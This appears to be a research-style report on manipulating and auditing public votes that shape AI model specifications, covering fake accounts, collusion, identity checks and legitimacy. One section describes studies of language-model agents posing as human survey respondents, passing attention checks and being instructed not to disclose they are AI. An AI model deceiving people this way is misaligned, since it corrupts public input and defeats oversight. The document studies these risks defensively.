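Any rule that gives small groups more influence gives people a reason to pretend to belong to one. In the 1,000-person example, S4, the plain-text rule, gets onto a two-rule list if each ballot from the 100 screen-reader users in group C counts six times. If organisers gave that weight to anyone who claimed to use a screen reader, a company could invent 100 screen-reader users and cast 600 votes. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities by one person or organisation a Sybil attack.

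Real people can organise too, and that isn't wrong in itself. A charity for blind people might email its members, explain S4 and ask them to vote for it. But software that looks for suspicious patterns may be unable to tell those members from 100 fake accounts, because both groups are new, arrive together and vote alike.

The baseline is ordinary majority counting. S4 has 415 approvals and S5, the rule on images and rich layout, has 815, so an attacker would need 401 fake supporters to lift S4 into second place.

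### Bridging: blocking and faking agreement

Under bridging, one hostile group can sink a statement, while a successful statement needs support everywhere. Anthropic's 2023 experiment had groups of 708 and 386 people and a cutoff of 0.723 for the product of their approval rates. Suppose everyone votes on every statement:

| Attacker's aim | Real approval in the two groups | Fake accounts needed in the smaller group |
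|---|---|---|
| Block a popular statement | 90% and 90% | 47 |
| Pass a one-sided statement | 90% and 20% | About 1,185 |

Under majority rule, pushing the popular statement below half would take about 876 fake accounts instead of 47.

The two attacks also need different defences. Identity checks can help against faked agreement, which requires accounts to pass as members of a group they don't belong to. But these checks wouldn't stop forty-seven real members of the smaller group from blocking a statement by voting against it when they privately think it is fine.

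#### Blocking

Truong and colleagues simulated Community Notes with some raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

Coordinated raters can suppress notes from just one political side. When bad raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular political leaning, fewer of those notes appeared once about 5 per cent of raters took part, and none appeared at about 20 per cent. Notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. Suppressing nine in ten targeted notes took between 5 and 19 per cent of raters, and took fewer when honest raters were polarised or chose what to rate by political side.

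X's code includes a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. It catches bad raters while they are rare, but once they exceed about 12 per cent of raters, they change the outcomes and their ratings start to look accurate. The filter could also remove honest people with unusual views, who disagree with the outcome more often than most, so a consultation shouldn't copy it.

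A sudden drop in successful statements from one side is a better warning sign. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent. However, the algorithm became worse at estimating which way notes leaned, so Truong and colleagues recommend classifying them by an independent method.

#### Faking agreement

Selvam and colleagues studied fake accounts that build up rating histories typical of opposing sides and then all support the same note. They calculated how many real notes on X could cross the publication threshold of 0.40 with fewer than ten such ratings. The cautious estimate uses only the range of political positions that fake accounts reached in a simulation, and the higher estimate uses the wider range found among real users.

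| Note's score before the attack | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The attack works best on mediocre notes and fails on notes that raters clearly reject. It would cost about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers, since X requires each rater to verify one. The attack needs far fewer accounts than the blocking simulations, but it targets a single note, whereas Truong and colleagues measured the suppression of a whole class of notes.

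The calculation covers only the core algorithm, and X has other defences. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. Following this research, it also began calculating a second score from ratings it had requested from contributors, and holding back notes whose two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1 per cent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost from $30 to about $3,000. According to Laprevotte, Meta concluded that its own version of the system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries.

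A consultation can use the same defence by assigning statements at random. If each participant votes on 34 of 275 statements, an attacker needs about 81 accounts to be likely to cast ten votes on a chosen one. But most real members of C won't see a statement about screen readers either. Organisers can reserve extra votes on it for people the recruiter had already identified as screen-reader users.

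Laprevotte proposes another safeguard, which is to publish a note only if its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published, and would remain so after one more strongly hostile rating. Organisers could similarly calculate how many added votes would reverse each result. They could then investigate a statement that passed by three votes more thoroughly than one that passed by 300.

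### Splitting credits between accounts

In quadratic voting, casting v votes takes v² credits, so an account's first votes take fewer credits than its later ones. Someone who opens more accounts can therefore cast more of these first votes. If a person divides c credits equally among k accounts, they can cast √(c/k) votes from each, for a total of k × √(c/k) = √(ck).

| Accounts | Credits in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
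|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Charging a fee for each account doesn't solve the problem, as *Concave is the New Linear* proves for organisations that vote with tokens on a blockchain, where anyone can open as many accounts as they like. Under quadratic voting, someone who spends 1,000 tokens from one account gets about 32 votes, the square root of 1,000. If each extra account costs one token, their best plan is to open 500 accounts with one token left in each, which gives 500 votes. Raising the fee to four tokens cuts this to 250 votes, but doubling the person's wealth would still double their votes, which quadratic voting is supposed to prevent.

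The paper replayed recent votes at five such organisations and found that matching all the honest votes would cost an attacker about 1,200 to 4,000 times less than under one token, one vote. At the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, the average cost fell from about $300 million to $75,000. That calculation assumes honest voters don't respond to a visible attack by voting in larger numbers.

An AI developer would normally give every participant 100 credits, so each fake account would add new credits rather than divide existing ones. A fake account could cast up to ten votes on a single question. Suppose real participants spend one credit each on S5, and it leads by 815 votes to 185. An attacker could block it with 64 fake accounts, compared with 631 under one person, one vote. If real participants spent ten credits each, the attacker would need 200 fake accounts.

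The developer has to know that each account belongs to a different person. Sharma and colleagues' Inclusive.AI platform gives each user a blockchain address and uses it to authenticate votes. The address can show which account cast a vote, but not whether one person has several accounts.

#### Collusion between real people

Real people can get part of this advantage by trading votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculates the gain for two voters who each care about a different project. If each spends 100 credits on their own project, each project gets ten votes. If both instead put 50 credits on each project, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes. If ten people split their credits evenly across ten projects, each project gets about 31.6 votes.

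Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying disadvantage of quadratic voting. Two voters with 100 credits each can agree to split their credits evenly between their two projects, which gives each project 14.1 votes instead of 10. But the trade is hard to enforce, because a voter who breaks the promise and spends all 100 credits on their own project gets it 10 + 7.1 = 17.1 votes. A secret ballot hides this from the other voter. It also makes it difficult for vote buyers to check that they got what they paid for, which matters because a bribed participant can deliver ten votes instead of one. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) makes a similar point about blockchain organisations, where quadratic voting strengthens small accounts that may be cheaper to bribe.

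Some systems encrypt votes so that voters can't prove how they voted. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* notes that usability problems have limited these systems to medium-sized groups.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) proposes protecting quadratic funding by auditing relatively small groups that contribute large amounts and imposing heavy penalties for fraud. In a consultation on AI, the 95 members of C who put all their credits against S5 would be such a group, and an audit should begin by asking them why they did so.

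#### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin has years of experience with fake accounts. In one 2022 funding round, 44,886 accounts contributed. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates that about 9,900 of them were fake, but the platform flagged 16,073 and removed their influence over subsidies. Even if it caught every fake, it also flagged about 6,150 real accounts, more than one in six of all the real ones. Gitcoin attributes the errors partly to having recently cut the number of accounts that people checked by hand from 12,000 to 3,000.

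Gitcoin calculates that removing the flagged accounts saved $879,000 in subsidies from fraud. The real figure is probably lower, since some of that money would have gone to projects that real donors supported. Many of the suspicious accounts belonged to people who did not care which projects won and hoped to receive free tokens later as a reward for being active. A paid survey creates a similar incentive to sign up twice, even for someone with no opinion about AI.

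During the same round, nearly 15,000 users set up Gitcoin's new Passport, which combines evidence such as linked social media accounts and biometric checks into a score. Owocki (2026), in *Identity Infrastructure*, a report on Gitcoin's website, says Passport reduced suspicious activity by roughly 60 per cent. He also points out that a linked account shows only that someone controls an account elsewhere, and that a determined attacker can have several such accounts.

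#### Discounting people who are linked

Another defence is to give less weight to support from connected people. An early version of this at Gitcoin reduced the dominance of the largest projects by 20 to 30 per cent, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. Miller and colleagues designed its successor, which compares groups of donors two at a time. For each pair, it leaves out people who belong to both groups, multiplies the two groups' remaining totals, and takes the square root. If two separate groups each give $8, the result is √(8 × 8) = 8. If one gives $16 and the other nothing, the result is zero.

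Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer managers, who all thought this distributed money better than before. But Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported. One manager complained that people who independently reached the same conclusion about a project "start getting penalized".

That penalty could remove almost all of group C's extra influence. When C's 95 opponents of S5 spend all their credits, they cast 950 votes and can block it. If the software detects that they vote alike and treats them as a single account with 9,500 credits, they get only √9,500, or about 97 votes, close to the 95 they would have under one person, one vote. The correction would reduce the influence of 95 blind people as much as that of 95 fake accounts.

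Organisers should therefore look for links between participants in data such as payment details or devices, rather than in their opinions. A person should check any matches, because several residents of a care home may share a computer.

### Claiming a guaranteed place

When 1,000 people choose ten statements under justified representation, a group needs 100 members to claim a place on the list. Fake accounts raise this quota slightly because they add to the number of participants, so an attacker needs 112 of them to force its own statement onto the list. Under majority counting, the attacker would need 601 fake accounts if the tenth most popular statement had 600 approvals.

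An attacker with 10 per cent of the accounts can therefore claim about a tenth of the list. That is much less than it could gain by blocking statements under bridging, but fake accounts also hurt real minorities by raising the quota. C has exactly 100 members, so a single fake participant raises the quota to 100.1 and C loses its claim. Organisers who promise a group a place should confirm the quota only after they remove fake accounts.

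### One claim in many wordings

Under novelty weighting, an attacker may not need extra accounts, because the same claim looks new each time it is reworded. In the earlier Polis calculation, a brand-new statement had a priority of 5.06, compared with 1.12 for a popular one. If 20 rewordings of one new claim compete with 100 popular statements, the rewordings make up about 47 per cent of the statements participants see next. If the software treated them as one statement, they would make up about 4 per cent.

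The newness bonus soon fades, so the attacker mostly gains attention. If rarity affects the final score, the gain is larger and permanent. Under the 1/m formula, if 100 accounts each word the same claim differently, it could count as 100 ideas that score 1 each instead of one idea that scores 0.01.

Organisers can look for duplicates in four steps:

1. Turn each statement into an embedding.
2. Compare every pair and pick out those with very similar numbers. Anthropic's participants submitted 1,127 statements, which make 634,501 pairs, so only software can do this part.
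3. Have a person check the pairs. "Always offer plain text" and "never offer plain text" may have similar embeddings but ask for opposite things.
4. Give confirmed duplicates one shared newness bonus, and count each supporter once across all the versions.

If the threshold for similarity is too strict, clever rewordings get through, but if it is too loose, a request about braille displays disappears into a general request about accessibility. Sharing the bonus among similar statements while keeping all the original wording limits the damage from mistakes, because someone can separate the statements again.

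Organisers could also limit each participant to one boosted statement at a time. This would stop someone with one account from flooding the list, but someone with 20 fake accounts could still submit 20 versions of the same statement.

### When the organisers choose the participants

Deliberative polling has the strongest protection against fake participants, because people need an invitation and must then spend hours discussing the topic by video. But the invitations often go to members of an online panel that anyone can join, and fake members may be much keener than real ones to accept. In the American part of Meta's 2023 forum, only 393 of the 4,082 people interviewed took part. If 1 per cent of those interviewed had been fake and all the fake ones had wanted to attend, about 29 of them would have been invited, because the organisers invited 968 of the 1,357 people who were interested.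 Those 29 could have made up 7 per cent of the participants.

Influencing the material that everyone reads would usually be easier than adding fake participants. If one fake participant among 393 changes an answer, support moves by a quarter of a percentage point. A slanted paragraph in the briefing that moves support by five points has the same effect as about 20 participants changing sides. The sponsor, the people who write the briefing and the people who choose the experts could all influence the material without a false identity. They can also keep an option off the survey.

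An outside committee offers some protection if it includes people who disagree with the sponsor and can publish their objections. Organisers should also publish earlier drafts, so that outsiders can see what the sponsor changed. They can test the wording of a question by giving each half of the sample a different version. With 393 participants, the test would reliably detect only differences larger than about ten points, so it can't replace careful review.

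### Language models that answer surveys

All these mechanisms rely on people telling the organisers what they think, and language models can now imitate them cheaply. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that answers a whole survey as an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the AI typed 17 every time. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models surpassed long ago.

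This respondent can also pass both checks for careless answers. It remembers its earlier answers, so asking a question twice doesn't expose it, and when asked for a reason, it can write a plausible one that fits its invented background.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood's study is far from showing real contamination, because an AI that can complete one survey still has to join a panel, build up a credible history and get past checks on its device and behaviour. They also object that Westwood did not release the code. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply, but their distinction between completing a survey and remaining in a panel undetected is still important.

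Estimates of AI use vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people on two recruitment sites in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their definition included people who used a chatbot to polish their own answer, and they could not confirm their suspicions. They found no AI agents completing the survey alone. When they tested several agents, many disclosed that they were AI or refused to take part. Westwood's results suggest that an attacker can prevent this with simple instructions.

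Detection works better against lazy users than against careful attackers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily recognised simple AI-written answers but did little better than guessing when an agent imitated a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues raised the average detection score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means the detector always rates an AI response as more suspicious than a human one. This improvement is useful, but a detector that started near 0.5 would still make many mistakes.

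Ten fake respondents among 1,000 change a poll's overall result by at most about one percentage point, but they can double the apparent support for a view that only ten real people hold. A consultation that gives extra weight to rare views therefore needs better protection against fake participants than a poll that reports what most people think, even if both use the same panel.

### What identity checks cost the people you want to hear

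Detectors miss some fake accounts and wrongly flag some real people, and these false alarms may affect minorities more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of real people. It would flag 40 fake accounts and about 48 real ones. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, since pasted text is one of the clearest signs of AI use. But people who dictate answers, use a translation tool or prepare text in an accessible editor may also paste it. If the detector flagged 20 per cent of screen-reader users, C would lose 20 of its 100 members.

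Checking identity before people take part can exclude even more of them. In a hypothetical example from Gitcoin, 20 of 100 accounts are fake. Strict verification leaves 20 accounts with full influence and 20 with partial influence, because many real people can't or won't complete it. Letting everyone in and then removing 15 suspicious accounts leaves 85, including seven fake ones. Gitcoin favours the second approach, but that approach is a poor choice for a vote that seven fake accounts could decide.

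*Concave is the New Linear* describes three problems with systems that try to issue one credential per person. These systems may require private information, exclude people who can't or won't enrol, or allow attackers to buy credentials from others. The first two problems are likely to affect many of the people a consultation is meant to reach. An undocumented migrant may have no suitable papers. Someone in a country that punishes homosexuality may not want to link their name to an opinion about it. A blind person may be unable to line up a passport with a phone camera.

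These losses can change the result. If 95 per cent of A and B complete a check but only 70 per cent of C do, 925 people remain and C's share falls from 10 to 7.6 per cent. The quota for a place on a ten-statement list is then 92.5, and C's 70 remaining members fall short of it.

Organisers can reduce the burden of checking participants by matching the strictness of each check to what it protects, as Owocki recommends. An email address may be enough for submitting a statement, since a fake account can do little harm if other people still have to approve its proposal. Extra votes and vetoes need stronger evidence. *Concave is the New Linear* also suggests combining quadratic voting with a minimum number of verified supporters, so that a proposal can't win with support from anonymous accounts alone.

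One organisation can check identity while another reads the answers. A charity for blind people could confirm that someone is a member and give them a single-use code, and the developer would see only the code and the vote. People without papers could take part by phone or in person through a local group they trust. The charity could issue codes for people who don't exist, so an independent auditor should contact a random sample of its members. If 20 of 100 codes were fake, a sample of ten would include at least one fake about nine times in ten.

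### How the mechanisms compare

The figures below come from the worked examples, so they depend on how real participants vote.

| Mechanism | What an attacker has to do | What it gains | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority weighting | Add 401 fake supporters to 1,000 real people | S4 moves into second place | One account per person |
| Bridging (blocking) | Add 47 hostile accounts to the smaller of Anthropic's two groups | Removes a statement with 90% support | Investigate sudden rejection by one group |
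| Bridging (faking agreement) | Pose as members of opposing groups; fewer than ten ratings can be enough for a mediocre note on X | A false appearance of common ground | Assign statements to participants at random |
| Quadratic voting | Add 64 accounts with 100 credits each, if real people spend one credit on S5 | Blocks S5 | One account per person, secret ballots and smaller budgets |
| Justified representation | Add 112 accounts that want the same statement | One place in ten | Confirm identities before setting the quota |
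| Novelty weighting | Reword one claim 20 times | Nearly half of the next places participants see | Group duplicates and keep the bonus out of the final count |
| Deliberative polling | Influence the sponsor, briefing or questions | Affects every participant at once | Review by opponents and published drafts |

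## Checking whether the result is accepted as legitimate

A consultation can keep out every fake account and still produce rules that many people reject. Surveys and experiments can establish whether people accept a result, but not whether they have good reason to, which depends on how the organisers reached it. People may trust a rigged vote because it was presented persuasively, or refuse a fair result simply because they dislike it.

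Losers' consent is political scientists' term for the willingness of outvoted people to accept a decision. The losers are usually a minority, but amplification can make them a majority. In the 1,000-person example, suppose extra weight for the screen-reader users in group C replaces S5, the rule on images and rich layout, with S4, the plain-text rule. If approvals of the two rules are independent within each group, about 527 participants wanted S5 but not S4, and about 127 wanted S4 but not S5. The change disappoints about four people for every one it pleases, and the disappointed people can fairly say that their rule had more support.

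### What losers object to

People consider a decision more legitimate when it matches their own opinion and, to a lesser extent, when the majority supports it. In *Majority representation and legitimacy*, Wratil and Waeckerle (2023) asked 4,176 people in five countries to rate the legitimacy of invented European Union decisions, on subjects such as refugees and consumer protection, from 1 to 7. Ratings were 1.54 points higher when the decision matched the respondent's own opinion, and 0.35 points higher when most people in the respondent's country and across the EU supported it. Majority support also raised ratings among respondents who disagreed with the decision.

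Someone in an overruled majority therefore has two reasons to object, while someone in an outvoted minority has one. Suppose S4 and S5 compete for one place, 900 people prefer S5, 100 prefer S4, and the same effects apply. Choosing S4 over S5 would lower the average rating by 0.8 × 1.54 + 0.35, or about 1.6 points. An organiser who looked only at average acceptance would almost never give a minority extra weight, however much it had at stake.

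Majority support mattered most to respondents with weak opinions on the issue, and most of groups A and B probably have weak opinions about answer formats. Details of the procedure, such as whether the EU had consulted the public, made very little difference. Enríquez and colleagues, however, cite research in which people were more willing to accept unfavourable outcomes if they thought the process was fair and inclusive. Both findings could be right, because reading one sentence about a consultation is very different from taking part in one.

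The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the majority affects legitimacy. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* reports experiments on referendums about EU membership with 17,956 people in six countries. People saw a result as legitimate only if it had a majority, but the margin and turnout also mattered. In *S.I. 10 Effects on losers*, a supplement to another experiment, the margin had no detectable effect on how fair 1,394 people on the losing side thought a decision was. Messages from a politician who had also lost did raise their fairness ratings. An organiser could copy this by asking someone in A who voted for S5 to explain why they accept S4, though a bad explanation might work just as well if people like the person giving it.

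### Losing after hearing the other side

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other participants makes losing easier to accept. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. The researchers arranged the results so that every participant lost every vote.

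Half the participants had first spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, the researchers randomly chose about half to see a chart after voting. The chart arranged interviewees by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who saw it had to open the profiles of three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of them. The others saw only the result and a brief justification.

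| Measure | Effect of the chart, in standard deviations | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

These figures apply to people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the chart raised trust by only 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing. The 0.18 figure is probably the better guide for a consultation that asks people to put in substantial effort. The interview itself made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations.

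The experiment also illustrates why acceptance is weak evidence that a decision deserves it. To make the results believable, the researchers selected profiles to match them. Supporters and opponents of the higher minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. Trust rose even though the researchers had chosen both the result and the crowd. That was acceptable in an experiment, but a developer could use the same technique to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

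Participants always learned that a majority had outvoted them, so we can't tell from the results how people react when their side is larger and still loses. In a follow-up interview, one participant rejected majority support as an explanation: "That's not a reason." People who think like this might accept S4 if someone explained what S5 would do to C, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How people judge the rules themselves

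Many people think voting is the wrong method when a minority has more to lose. In *When should the majority rule?*, Bor, Mazepus and colleagues gave 690 people in Denmark, Hungary, India, Russia and the United States short stories about groups that disagreed. In one, seven of ten people want to eat sushi and the other three have fish allergies. In the control version, "some" people prefer each restaurant and nobody mentions allergies. Across all the stories, participants chose a vote 54 per cent of the time in the control version, but 23 per cent of the time when there was a vulnerable minority. Their choice of consensus rose from 25 to 51 per cent. The pattern held in every country.

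The allergy story closely resembles C's situation. But the participants were judging other people's disputes, and Bor and colleagues warn that people in the majority might favour voting when their own interests are involved. Participants also had no option to give the minority extra votes, so the study is better evidence for letting a vulnerable group block a decision than for giving its votes extra weight.

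Proportional rules also do well when people judge a vote they took no part in. The method of equal shares, which some cities use to decide which local projects to fund, gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can jointly afford it. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) showed 180 students in Zurich the results of a fictional vote under this method and under the usual one, which funds the projects with the most votes.

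| | Most votes | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness before an explanation (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 3.61 |
| Fairness after an explanation | 2.97 | 3.93 |
| Said they understood the method well, after a detailed account of how it works | 87% | 49% |

Under the most-votes method, students thought the result was fairer if more of their own choices had won. Yang and colleagues found no significant link under equal shares, which is an encouraging sign that people will accept a result even when their choices lose. However, none of the students lost a real project.

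Real budgets do produce such losers. In the Swiss city of Aarau, equal shares funded 17 projects where the usual method would have funded seven, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024). Across 811 real votes, though, equal shares was likely to leave out some of the four most popular projects. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) found that the method made the least satisfied minority happier at the majority's expense and lowered average satisfaction.

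People are more cautious about AI. The people Fulay and colleagues interviewed afterwards generally accepted it for collecting and summarising opinions, but not for making the final decision when the stakes were high. Some feared it would change their words. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of its output. The problem is worse for a model specification if the developer uses its own model to summarise complaints about that model's behaviour.

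None of these studies tests whether people accept a model specification, with or without amplified minority input. They also don't test how the public reacts when a randomly chosen panel overrules a majority. Inclusive.AI's participants rated its process at about 4 out of 5, but they had only voted on how a model should describe a video.

A developer could run the missing experiment cheaply. They would show one random group a specification containing S1, the rule about saying when unsure, and S5. They would show a second group S1 and S4, with an explanation of why C's votes counted for more. About 400 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the majority-support effect in the EU study.

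### Who may set the weights

Tessler and colleagues describe a public process that settled a similar question, how to weigh different considerations when allocating donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add, which critics thought might discriminate against older people. After public consultations open to everyone affected, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, and an AI developer would revise its model specification many times in that period.

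Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that any arrangement for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. For voting weights, this would mean that people like those in A, B and C help choose the criterion, the developer publishes it, and somebody outside the company can overturn a decision that departs from it.

The organisers should fix the weights before anyone sees the votes. Otherwise, someone could pick the winner by choosing whether to weight C's ballots by five or six, and could probably justify either number. The organisers should also publish in advance the length of the list, the cutoff and which groups will be counted separately.

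When the votes reveal a vulnerable group that nobody had anticipated, the organisers should leave the first result unchanged, publish a new criterion and hold a second vote on the disputed rule.

#### Should participants approve the rule?

Asking participants to approve the weights is circular, because that vote also needs weights. If everyone has one vote on whether C should get extra weight, the 900 people in A and B can vote it down. If C gets extra weight in that vote, the organisers have already assumed that it should.

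One solution is to choose the rule before people know which side they will be on. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* describes an experiment in which people, before learning their own preferences, proposed how large a majority a decision should require.

However, people who don't know which side they would be on could still disagree. Given the earlier scores for how well the chatbot serves each person, those who cared only about the average would still choose S5, while those who feared a very bad result might choose S4.

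Real participants also know already whether they use a screen reader. The organisers could instead ask a separate random panel whether, in general, people who couldn't use a product under one option should have more say in the choice. The panel would answer without knowing which groups or rules were involved, much like the people who judged the story about fish allergies.

### When the company can refuse

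Even perfectly chosen weights achieve little if the developer can ignore the result. If it refuses S4, the second place goes back to S5 and C's extra votes change nothing. In OpenAI's 2025 review, staff could decline any proposal, and they declined or postponed some that had considerable support.

Under these conditions, the company makes the decision and public input is only advice. Advice can still be useful, but participants should know that their role is advisory. A developer that wants to share some authority could commit to adopting the selected rules unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies, such as illegality or a risk of serious harm. It would publish those grounds before the vote, explain each refusal by a set date, and let an outside body review it. The company would still control the model, but it could no longer quietly drop a rule because it was inconvenient.

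#### The case for an independent assembly

A citizens' assembly could be that outside body. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), though to address how fast companies should develop AI rather than how models should behave. They argue that each company and government would accept a slower pace if it trusted the others to slow down too. That trust requires checks on what everyone is doing and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators can't reassure a rival when the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

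The same reasoning applies to voting weights. An auditor who works for the developer and applies its criteria won't reassure participants who suspect that the developer chose its weights to get a convenient result. An assembly could also consider the reasons for a weight, whereas polls give only broad indications of what people think of a proposal, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

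Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues, so an assembly can easily include nobody with a rare view. Fulay and colleagues say assemblies can cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tessler and colleagues warn that the time assemblies take can leave well-resourced groups over-represented. An assembly that decides by simple majority could also outvote C, just as the original participants did.

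Independence and power are harder to arrange. Somebody has to pay for the assembly, choose its experts and write its briefing, and its decisions would bind a company only if the company agreed to follow them or a law required it to. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but these don't bind developers. An assembly therefore seems best suited to setting the criterion for extra weight and reviewing refusals, which it could do without voting on hundreds of statements.

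### An audit of the five statements

Whoever sets the weights, an outside auditor can check how much they matter:

1. Before the vote, publish the aggregation rules that the audit will compare.
2. Count the same ballots under each of them.
3. Flag every statement whose place depends on the choice of rule or weight.
4. Report approval by group, for each statement and for the whole list.
5. Ask minority participants whether the process heard them.

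For a list of two in the 1,000-person example, the second and third steps produce this:

| Aggregation rule | Selected |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | S1, S5 |
| Each ballot from C counts six times | S1, S4 |
| C can veto one statement | S1, S2 |
| Bridging, with C as a separate group | S1, S4 |
| Bridging, with C merged into B | S1, S5 |
| Bridging along one line of opinion | S1, S5 |
| Justified representation: pick the most popular statement, set aside its supporters, repeat | S1, S5 |

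In the last row, 150 people don't approve of S1. If approvals are independent within each group, about 110 of them approve of S5, and no more than about 81 approve of any other statement.

S1 is selected under every rule in the table, and would be whatever weight C's ballots had. S5 is flagged because it is not selected when C has extra votes, a veto or recognition as a separate group. S5 is selected under four of the seven rules, but the auditor shouldn't treat that as a score, since listing more rules of one type would change it. The table leaves out rarity scoring, which put S1 last, because that formula gives zero to a statement everyone supports. The auditor should justify such exclusions before the vote. S5 may still be the right choice, but the developer has to explain publicly why it treated C as it did.

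The auditor should also check how easily each result could change. With a weight of six, S4 beats S5 by 915 to 840. If 13 of the 95 C members who reject S5 had not voted, S5 would have won by 840 to 837. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, ran four budgeting votes with 1,800 participants. Results under the most-votes method changed considerably with turnout and ballot format, but results under equal shares stayed stable even when most people didn't vote. Recounting random halves of the ballots would show whether a result depends heavily on who votes.

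Approval by group shows who is left without a rule they approve of. If the list contains S1 and S5, about 40 people approve of neither rule. About 28 of them belong to C, which is 28 per cent of that group, while the rest make up only about 1 per cent of everyone else. If the list contains S1 and S4, 78 people approve of neither rule. They make up about 9 per cent of A and B, and none belong to C. A report that gave only the totals would make the first list look better for everyone, although it is worse for C.

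The auditor should ask C's members twice whether they feel heard, once before the result and once after. One of Fulay and colleagues' interviewees admitted to feeling heard when a vote went their way and unheard when it didn't. If most of C felt heard until S5 won, the later drop mainly reflects disappointment. If they already felt unheard before the result, the problem lies in the process. The auditor can check their answers against the record by asking them to point to where the organisers responded to their request for plain text. If S4 wins, the auditor should ask the same questions of the 527 people who wanted S5 but not S4.
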